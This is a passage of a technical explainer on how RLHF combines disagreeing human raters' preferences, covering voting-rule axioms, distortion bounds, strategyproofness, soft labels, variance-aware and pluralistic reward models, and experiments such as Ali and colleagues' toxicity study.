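*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes near-copies like C as a particular problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others, but somebody then has to decide what counts as close. The survey also notes that the Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable. Its supporters see this as compromise, while critics say it rewards bland responses.

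Siththaranjan and colleagues worry more about people with a lot at stake. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose reading about it is worth 10 points to each of 20 students and minus 1 point to each of the other 80. Including it adds 120 points overall, but 80 of the 100 students prefer an answer without it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

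Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by average value if raters' differences from the average follow the same pattern for every response. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because the grant matters far more to some students than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always rank responses by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

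### Fairness conditions that training can break

Economists and political scientists often judge voting rules by axioms, conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward learning:

- **Pareto optimality.** If every rater prefers one response to another, it should get the higher reward.
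- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent that ranking, the rewards should follow it.

The Borda count meets the first condition but not the second, as the three-response example shows. Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training and a wide class of other convex losses can fail both conditions when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the response.

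Training can reverse a unanimous preference, and a simplified example shows how. Suppose a reward model sees only two features of an answer, the number of examples and the number of paragraphs of background. Sixty per cent of raters value each example at 3 and each paragraph at 1. The other 40% want short answers and value each example and each paragraph at −1. In nearly all the comparisons in the data, the two answers differ by one example or one paragraph.

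In both kinds of comparison, 60% of raters choose the longer answer, so the model learns a weight of ln(1.5), or about 0.41, for each example and each paragraph. Suppose a new answer X has one more example and two fewer paragraphs than another new answer Y. The first group prefers X by 3 − 2 = 1, and the second by −1 + 2 = 1. Everyone prefers X, but the model gives it a reward 0.41 lower than Y's.

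A different pair of weights would have respected the unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues also assume in the general proof that each rater's own ranking fits a linear reward, so the failure comes from the fitting, not from a lack of suitable rewards. They propose a rule that meets both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top in Copeland order while respecting every unanimous preference.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the original proof but say the result still holds after correcting it. They also describe a newer theorem by Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy, from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). Replacing the linear reward with a polynomial of limited degree doesn't prevent either failure. If the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly,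 the trained reward agrees with unanimous preferences but can still contradict a consistent majority.

These theorems show that failures are possible, but not that they are common. Developers usually train the whole network, so the features aren't fixed, and raters seldom all agree about anything difficult. Still, a reward model can learn to judge a rare trade-off wrongly from thousands of correct labels about simpler ones.

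### How far average welfare can fall

Breaking an axiom might not matter much if users were still well served on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad the average can get. They assign every user a value between 0 and 1 for each response and assume that each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model:

P(user prefers A to B) = σ(s × (u(A) − u(B)))

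Here u is the value to that user, and s measures how sharply choices follow values. When s is 5, a user who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A 99% of the time. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the trained model delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users could get, on average, as little as half the value that was possible.

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

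(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

even with unlimited users. For large s this is about s/2. The table also gives an upper limit for RLHF without a Kullback-Leibler penalty, which is the square of this number.

| s | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
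| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent raters make the problem worse, because their occasional errors are what reveals how close a choice was.

The proof of the lower limit uses another case in which every reward gap is zero. In this case, s = 5 and there is a long list of responses. About 20% of users value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. The other 80% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special response and the majority leans only slightly against it, so the special response wins about half its comparisons. All the other pairs are also tied. The special response is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but no method can identify the special response from the votes.

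Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower limit. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than learning a reward. This also works when preferences go in a circle, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because a mixture can give each response a share. No set of single scores can represent such a circle. Nash learning makes the best use of the votes, but it can't recover how strongly raters preferred one response to another, because the votes don't record that.

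The Kullback-Leibler penalty, which keeps the trained model close to its starting point, can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues construct a case where nearly all comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never produces. The trained model can realistically choose only between the other two responses, whose rewards depend on how each compares with the rare one. A tiny minority's enthusiasm can then give the less valuable of the two a higher reward.

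Oko and colleagues trace the exponential growth to this mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting model writes. With a cap on extreme rewards and no mismatch, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to s, so it is within a constant factor of the best possible. They find that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Some mismatch is normal in practice. HelpSteer2, for example, pairs responses from several models.

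This is good news for ordinary RLHF, but it only concerns the average. A model can have a distortion of 1 and still serve a minority badly on every prompt.

### Whether graded scores solve the problem

Strength ratings provide some of the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained by regression on raters' values for each response converges to the average value, however much the raters differ. With these ratings, the chatbot would mention the Pell Grant. Whitfill and Slocum's argument for recording strength was about one person's priorities across prompts, but here the strengths come from different people, so the developer has to put them on one scale.

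Adding up scores assumes that one person's "much better" equals another's. Suppose the two dissenters in the driving example give 3 or −3 to almost everything, while the other three rarely go beyond 1. If the developer divides each rater's scores by their usual size, all five scores become 1 or −1 and A wins by three to two. This correction turns the ratings back into votes, which is wrong if the dissenters do care more. The developer can't tell from the scores alone whether they do.

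Measuring preferences in dollars doesn't make them comparable across raters, because a dollar is worth more to a poor rater than to a rich one. Any common scale requires a judgment about how much each rater's feelings should count. Developers could give each rater an equal vote, rescale everyone's scores to the same spread, or count every dollar equally, and each choice favours different people.

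Even a perfect common scale would leave the moral question of which strong preferences should count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The low-income students have a strong claim because they need the money, but a fanatic might report an equally strong preference about what everyone else may read. Both could give a score of −3, so the developer needs their reasons to tell the two cases apart.

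There are other ways to learn about strength of preference that don't require raters to put a number on it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes results in which, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per rater instead of one are enough to work out the mix of opinions in the population. The time a rater takes to answer can also indicate strength, but it would presumably vary with reading speed as well.

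### Raters who exaggerate

A rater who knows that the developer averages scores has a reason to exaggerate their own. In the table, some of the three raters who gave A a +1 change it to +3, but nobody changes which response they prefer. The soft-label column shows the reward lead for A that fits best when "slightly better" means a 75% chance that the rater's choice is right and "much better" means 95%.

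| Raters who exaggerate | Mean score | Lead for A with soft labels | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 | −0.12 | 1 |
| One | −0.2 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Two | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Three | 0.6 | 0.36 | 3 |

With soft labels, one exaggerating rater is enough to change the winner from B to A. A plain average takes two. The first moves the mean a third of the way to the opposite result, and the second changes the winner. Once all three exaggerate, every score is 3 or −3, so the ratings are equivalent to votes. The scale limits the damage because no one can give a score above 3. If raters could enter any price, one could outweigh the other four.

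Votes can be manipulated too. In the three-response example, B wins the Borda count by 70% to 60%. If two of A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 50% and A wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore suggests rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging. A reviewer might still notice these false votes, because the raters have to call the worse response better, whereas a rater who writes +3 instead of +1 only overstates a feeling, which nobody else can check.

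Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who try to steer the trained model. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying, whatever the others do. Two existing methods for learning from diverse raters are not strategyproof. With one, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

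They also prove that a strategyproof method, one in which raters gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value with k raters in the worst case, or a fifth with five raters. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections. Under this theorem, a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options, and both can turn out very badly for everyone else.

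Under extra assumptions, a median does better. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate a separate reward for each rater, take the median of each parameter and choose cautiously where data are scarce. A rater can then gain only a little by lying, and the possible gain shrinks as each rater labels more examples. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the developer can adjust each feature independently.

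The last column of the table shows how using a median limits the effect of exaggeration. The median stays at 1 until all three of A's supporters exaggerate, and even then the winner doesn't change. But for the same reason, the median doesn't reflect how strongly the dissenters feel, so it picks A, just as the vote does. A developer who wants to count strong feelings has to accept some risk that people will fake them.

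Payment is another possible defence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that pay people for truthful opinions when nobody knows the right answer. The simplest schemes pay raters for agreeing with one another, much like the bonuses that Whitfill and Slocum offered. Under such a scheme, the two dissenters who noticed the false claim about insurance would have earned less.

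It is unclear how much of this matters for today's datasets. Hired raters who see thousands of unrelated prompts have little to gain from steering the model, and they may not know how the developer combines their scores. The risk of steering is greater when feedback comes from users, or from organised groups with a stake in what a chatbot says about them.

### The defence of a single reward

Supporters of a single reward can reply that much disagreement comes from error rather than from different values. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that fitting one reward to everyone's judgments makes sense if raters are all trying, with some error, to see the same truth. In the version of the driving example with the false claim about insurance, three raters missed the right answer, so keeping both opinions would only preserve their mistake.

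Some recorded preferences may not be opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions about values without having a view, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the least consistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. Developers who model every disagreement as a difference in values would build some of this noise into their models. The result also counts against simple averaging, because the inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions and didn't cancel out.

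Critics can point to disagreements where several answers are legitimate. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Twenty Malaysians marked three responses to each of 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses, so picking one winner discards an answer that most raters accepted.

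That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The result also gives some support to combining raters, because if most people accept several answers, a model that always gives one of them will disappoint few users.

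A product also needs a default, because the woman who asks about her father wants advice and the chatbot has to suggest something first. Nash learning would sometimes draw its answer from a mixture, so she might be told to start with the doctor one day and with her father the next. For some subjects, such as help with dangerous requests, most developers would want the same policy for everyone. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) argues for several rewards but accepts that a shared standard may be reasonable for safety.

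One proposal is to train a small set of reward models whose disagreements match those of the raters. If 60% of raters prefer A, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. The proposal includes a proof that a small set can do this approximately, without any record of who gave which judgment. But many different mixtures of people can produce the same percentages, so the models don't necessarily correspond to real groups.

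The developer must still decide how to use the set. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, merging the answers into one, choosing the model that fits a user's stated preference, or drawing a model at random in proportion to its weight. Someone must decide what goes into a merged answer. Random selection avoids that decision, but in the version with the factual error it would give 60% of users the false claim about insurance.

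Matching answers to users has the clearest benefit. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two groups of equal size, each of which values only its own favourite response. Any policy that treats all users the same, including a random mixture, delivers half of the possible value, while one that takes each user's group into account delivers all of it. Their method guarantees good average results within every group at once, even when the groups overlap, but someone has to list the groups before training and the system needs data on who belongs to them.

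Separate rewards therefore still leave the choice that a single reward hides to whoever defines the groups, discards models that seem too extreme or picks the model for each user. That can be an improvement, because a user who picks a style of answer at least knows there was a choice. But Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can reinforce people's biases. The user also isn't always the person with the most at stake. In the driving example, matching the answer to the user would let the daughter decide how to approach her father, even though the dissenters objected that he should have a say.

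## What different ways of combining raters do to the trained model

The theorems about voting rules prove that combining raters can go wrong, but they don't show how much the choice of rule matters in practice. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this by combining one set of human ratings in several ways, training language models on each version and comparing the results.

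### How far the raters disagreed

The team recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a site that finds participants for online studies. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. That produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response. A model without safety training wrote the responses, and was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy, so that some would be harmful.

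Raters disagreed in 85% of cases, but this counts "agree" against "strongly agree" as a disagreement, and three people picking from five options at random would differ 96% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is more informative. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For toxicity, it was 0.38 among women and the same among men.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. Both figures are changes in odds, and the corresponding changes in probability are smaller. If a woman has a 50% chance of giving at least a certain toxicity rating, a comparable man has a 45% chance. For emotional awareness, a 50% chance for a White participant corresponds to 59% for a Black participant, and a 50% chance for a liberal corresponds to 56%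 for a conservative. The team tested 70 group effects and found seven statistically significant, while chance alone would produce three or four. Most of the seven are too strong to be due to chance, and none concerns the country participants lived in.

### Five ways to combine the same ratings

The team used five rules to prepare the toxicity ratings, then trained seven small language models on each version with DPO. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The last column of the table shows the average change in this score caused by training. The third column shows the result of each rule for the question about the father who may have to stop driving, where three raters gave +1 for A and two gave −3.

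| Rule | Labels left | Result for the driving question | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | Three labels for A, two for B | −0.242 |
| Mean, rounded | 1,761 | B slightly better | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | A slightly better | −0.158 |
| One random rater | 1,761 | A slightly better (60% chance) or B much better (40%) | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | About 260 | Dropped | −0.039 |

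Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority vote did, and about six times as much as requiring full consensus did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is informative and that discarding it makes models less safe.

The full-consensus result is weak evidence for this because the training set was probably small. Ali and colleagues don't give the size of each training set, but raters agreed exactly on only about 15% of responses, which leaves roughly 260 labels, a twentieth of the full number. A fair test would compare training on those labels with training on 260 responses chosen at random.

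Training on the mean rating worked about as well as keeping every rating, even though the mean, like the majority vote, leaves only one label per response. Three ratings of 3 have the same mean as a 1, a 3 and a 5. One possible reason the mean did better than the majority vote is that a minority of raters can shift a mean but not a majority. Another is that three raters on a five-point scale often produce no majority. Ratings of 1, 3 and 4, for example, are a three-way tie, which the team broke at random. The "majority" label was therefore often one person's opinion, which would explain why it barely beat picking one rater at random.

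Averaging also evens out differences in how people use the scale. For DPO, the team paired a better-rated response with a worse-rated one. Each participant saw only five responses drawn at random, so the two ratings usually came from different people. The experiment is good evidence for using all the ratings instead of one per response, but the mean would probably also do well if most disagreement were noise.

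### Five points, three or two

The team also compared rating scales while keeping every rating. The five-point scale changed toxicity by −0.242, the three-point scale by −0.225 and the two-point scale by −0.198. The five-point scale's reduction was 22% larger than the two-point scale's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). The paper reports almost the same p-value for five points against three but describes that result as marginal, so the second p-value may be a misprint.

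All these ratings came from the same five-point form. The three-point version merges "agree" with "strongly agree", and the binary version also drops every neutral rating. People might have answered differently if the form had offered only two options.

Some or all of the gain from the extra levels may again come from having more training pairs. Plain DPO ignores how far apart two ratings are, so the extra levels can only have changed which pairs the models trained on. On a binary scale, a response rated "toxic" and one rated "strongly toxic" are tied and form no pair, and dropping the neutral ratings removes more pairs.

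### What the toxicity score leaves out

None of this measures how well the trained models represent the raters. A model that refused every request would produce almost no toxic text, whatever the raters thought of refusals. The team could have measured representation by checking whether each trained model's preferences predict the ratings of people left out of the training data.

GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time, on 50 responses. That is reasonable for an automatic scorer, but the participants may have different standards from both GPT-4o-mini and the experts. Such a difference would matter most for another of the team's experiments, which trained models on one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on White participants' ratings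 scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher than those trained on conservatives' by a similar amount.

Some groups' ratings may teach emotional awareness better, or GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness may be closer to those White liberals would give. If people from each group judged the trained models, each group might prefer the model trained on its own ratings.

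Combining different criteria also made training less effective at reducing toxicity. Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, but adding pairs rated for emotional awareness shrank the reduction to 0.159. Emotional awareness improved no more than it did with either kind of rating alone (the differences were not significant). Developers who pool helpfulness and safety labels into one dataset may similarly lose some of the benefit of each.

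### What raters disagree about

Whether disagreement is worth keeping depends on its cause. Zhang and colleagues examined the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings and the MultiPref ratings, where raters disagreed on 39% of pairs. They read 100 pairs with disagreement from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. The table gives the percentage of these pairs in which each cause played a part, and a pair can have several causes.

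| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20 | 22 |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38 | 44 |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Taste in writing | Two recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10 | 10 |
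| Safety | Whether to suggest ways to discipline a pet physically | 16 | 0 |
| Ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4 | 4 |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5 | 4 |
| Two ways of refusing | Replies to a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20 | 0 |
| Errors | A response that names the wrong algorithm | 14 | 24 |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement between raters in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Disputes over safety and refusals are common in MultiPref but almost absent from HelpSteer2, so the causes depend heavily on the prompts. A developer can't assume that another dataset will have the same mix of causes.

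The categories are also hard to apply. When three of the researchers labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With samples this small, a share of 24% could easily be off by 8 percentage points.

Ordinary reward models don't capture any of these divisions among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one by regression on the combined HelpSteer2 scores and measured the gap it predicted between two responses. The average gap was 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most saw a tie. It was 1.22 where raters diverged, and larger, at 1.34, where some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

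Training on every rating instead reduced the gaps to 0.68 for agreed winners and 0.34 for ties, but the model still treated divided pairs much like agreed ones. So although keeping all the ratings was the best rule in Ali and colleagues' experiment, it is not enough to make a single reward reflect where people disagree.

Language models that grade benchmark answers have a similar fault. They consistently pick a winner even when people disagree about which answer is better, so they mark down a model that refuses an unsafe request or asks what an unclear prompt means. A developer who relies on such benchmarks could undo the benefit of a more careful reward model.

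### What comments can tell apart

Comments can show that raters made mistakes or read the prompt differently, but differences in taste are harder to tell from differences in values. A rater who calls a plan for the father "too bossy" may dislike its tone or may think it denies the father a say.

Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians which of three responses were acceptable, with a brief reason each time. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a practical answer about office life. Two also accepted a second answer because it explained the tension between the national language and the habits of private firms. For a prompt about a village proverb, two raters accepted a second answer because it read the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. From the votes alone, these second answers would look like weaker versions of the first, but the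 written reasons show that raters valued them for different qualities.

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the point, and their counts are weaker evidence for it. All three raters accepted more than one response on 21.5% of prompts, but random acceptance at the same overall rate would give about 18%. The counts do show that a technical detail can matter a lot. Picking one winner per prompt gave the first response 57 wins and the second 36, although raters accepted the second slightly more often (220 times against 212). The top responses tied on 44 of the 107 prompts, so the tie-breaking rule may have produced much of that lead.

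PRISM (2024) gathered feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Chua and colleagues cite it as evidence that preferences depend on the person and the context. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries. The participants' preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading language models.

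This creates a problem that no rule for combining raters can fix, because raters can only disagree about responses they see. If both answers told the daughter to start with the doctor, the two raters who object to that could say so in a comment, but they would have no better answer to vote for. Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead prompted the model to generate candidates that differ from one another. This greatly improved how well alignment methods learned people's varied preferences. The team used the approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons.

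Researchers can also look for patterns in raters' choices. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each text with a few active features out of a large set, and then check which features raters favour. Across seven datasets, they found a small number of features that people can interpret. For example, Reddit users like jokes and informality, while the raters in PRISM and in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data dislike them. If a developer merges these datasets, the opposing preferences partly cancel out, even though each group has a clear preference.

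Such features can identify taste on a large scale without any comments. They are less likely to identify a mistake like the false claim about insurance, because the data may contain no others like it. Comments and features would therefore work best together, but neither Chua's team nor Movva's tests how accurately the combination would sort disagreements by cause.

### Soft labels from vote shares

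The simplest way to keep information about disagreement is to train on the share of votes. The loss is the same as for soft labels based on strength, but p is the fraction of raters who chose A. For the driving question, p is 3/5, which gives A the same lead of 0.41 as training on the five votes separately.

The developer needs several raters per pair and has to keep the votes that filters such as NVIDIA's remove. Even then, three or four votes give only a rough estimate of how many people prefer each response. If 80% of all people prefer A, all three raters will pick A about half the time, and the label will be 100%.

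Zhang and colleagues' results show that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on every vote is less confident overall than one trained on majority labels, even on pairs where no rater disagreed. On MultiPref, the average probability the model gave the agreed winner fell from 79% with majority labels to 67% with every vote. For pairs that most raters called a tie, the figure fell from 66% to 58%.

Soft labels don't distinguish indifference from a bitter dispute either. The developer still has to decide whose votes to count, because a different group of raters would give a different p.

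### A reward with a mean and a spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each response two numbers, a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. They treat a rater's opinion of the response as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. The chance of preferring A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

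where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a number into a probability much as σ does.

Comparisons alone can't determine s, which should be large for a response that divides people. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the two means could differ by 0.36 with both standard deviations at 1, or by 3.6 with both at 10. Raters hardly care in the first case and feel strongly on both sides in the second, but the votes are the same. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same factor never changes a predicted vote. Since raters only compare responses to the same prompt, the factor could even differ from prompt to prompt.

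The team's solution is to add anchor labels, which record whether a response is above a low threshold τ₁ and whether it is above a high threshold τ₂. In effect, each response gets a grade of bad, normal or good. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the shares of opinions above each threshold, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and people grade two responses, X and Y.

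| | Bad | Normal | Good | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Y | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 | 3.9 |

A vote between X and Y would be tied, but the grades show that most people find X ordinary, while Y pleases some and annoys others. The training loss is the soft-label loss for the votes plus λ times the loss for predicting the grades, where λ sets how much the grades count.

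In simulations with known means and spreads, the anchored model recovered both, but models trained only on comparisons did not. It also did better than the alternatives on four datasets of divided preferences, including when used to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers.

The weak point is the source of the grades. Few datasets include them, so the team derived them from the scores of another reward model or of language-model judges. But the proof assumes that a grade reflects the same varied human opinions as the votes. A single machine score can't show that 40% of people find a response bad and 40% find it good. HelpSteer2's separate helpfulness ratings, from several people per response, look like a better source.

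Zhang and colleagues also model rewards as distributions and train on every rater's judgments. Their models scored 0.16 higher in AUROC at telling divided pairs from agreed ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed one, so it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

The developer still has to decide how to handle a large spread. Ranking by the mean treats X and Y as equal. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean favours X, and this method suits medical advice better than comedy. The spread also doesn't show why raters disagree.

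### A few rewards that match the votes

Halpern and colleagues, who propose a small set of rewards that split as raters do, measure any mismatch as a calibration error, averaged over pairs:

error = (share of the rewards' weight that favours A − share of raters who favour A)²

On the driving question, a single reward must favour either A or B. If it favours A, its error is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. Two rewards, one favouring A with a weight of 0.6 and one favouring B with a weight of 0.4, have an error of zero.

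The set can be small even when the population is large. Suppose each rater had a known personal reward and the developer drew k of these rewards at random. The expected error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k), so 25 rewards would bring it to 0.01 or less. But nobody knows these rewards, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly matched set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with exact vote shares. Their practical method trains one reward model at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones, and adjusts the weights as it goes.

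The resulting sets had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward. This is easy to achieve because the measure counts only which response a reward favours, not by how much. A Bradley-Terry reward that scores one response 0.41 higher than the other predicts a 60:40 split exactly, but the measure doesn't count this. The main advantage of a set is that each reward can train its own language model, so some users can get the answer a minority prefers.

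A set could also include a reward that almost nobody would endorse. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove such outliers without ruining the set's calibration, but the guarantee is weak with realistic numbers. Suppose even the best reward disagrees with a random rater 16% of the time, and the set's calibration error is 0.001. Under one setting of the theorem, a reward counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with raters 99% of the time, and removing all such rewards could raise the error to 0.08. Real sets may do much better than this worst case.

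The method needs many votes per pair. With three raters, chance alone adds an average of 0.08 to the measured error on a pair that splits 60:40, so even a perfect set of rewards would look inaccurate. The developer also has to choose how many rewards to keep, how extreme they can be and which one to use for a given user.

A simpler alternative is to train the language model itself to answer in the same proportions as people do. Jo (2026) did this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, using a small Llama model and multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. On unseen questions, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. But a model trained in a similar way on answers from a game show lost some of its ability to write creatively. Matching proportions also makes more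 sense for opinions than for facts, since a model that copied the public's beliefs would repeat the public's mistakes.

### A reward for each rater

The last approach gives every rater a personal reward. Movva and colleagues tried this on Community Alignment, using the features they had extracted from the text. In its simplest form, the reward for rater i is a weighted sum:

reward for rater i = Σⱼ (rater i's weight on feature j) × (amount of feature j in the response)

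One rater might weight jokes positively and another negatively. Personal weights predicted raters' choices better, which suggests that at least some disagreement comes from stable taste rather than carelessness.

The team let only subjective features vary between raters. This is a sensible way to separate taste from error, because a rater who overlooks mistakes doesn't end up with a personal reward that favors inaccuracy. Raters could then differ over how blunt the advice to the daughter should be, but not over whether the claim about insurance is true.

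Personal weights require a record of who made each judgment and enough judgments from each person. Ali and colleagues' participants rated five responses each, far too few to estimate even ten weights, and new users have no ratings. A developer could use demographic groups instead, but Halpern and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Ali and colleagues also found low agreement among women and among men.

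The developer also has to decide which features are subjective, and refusals are a hard case. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss in general performance. This gain came from overruling the voters, whereas Ali and colleagues had made models less toxic by counting every rating. The difference probably arose because Ali's raters judged toxicity directly, while LMArena's users only chose the answer they preferred.
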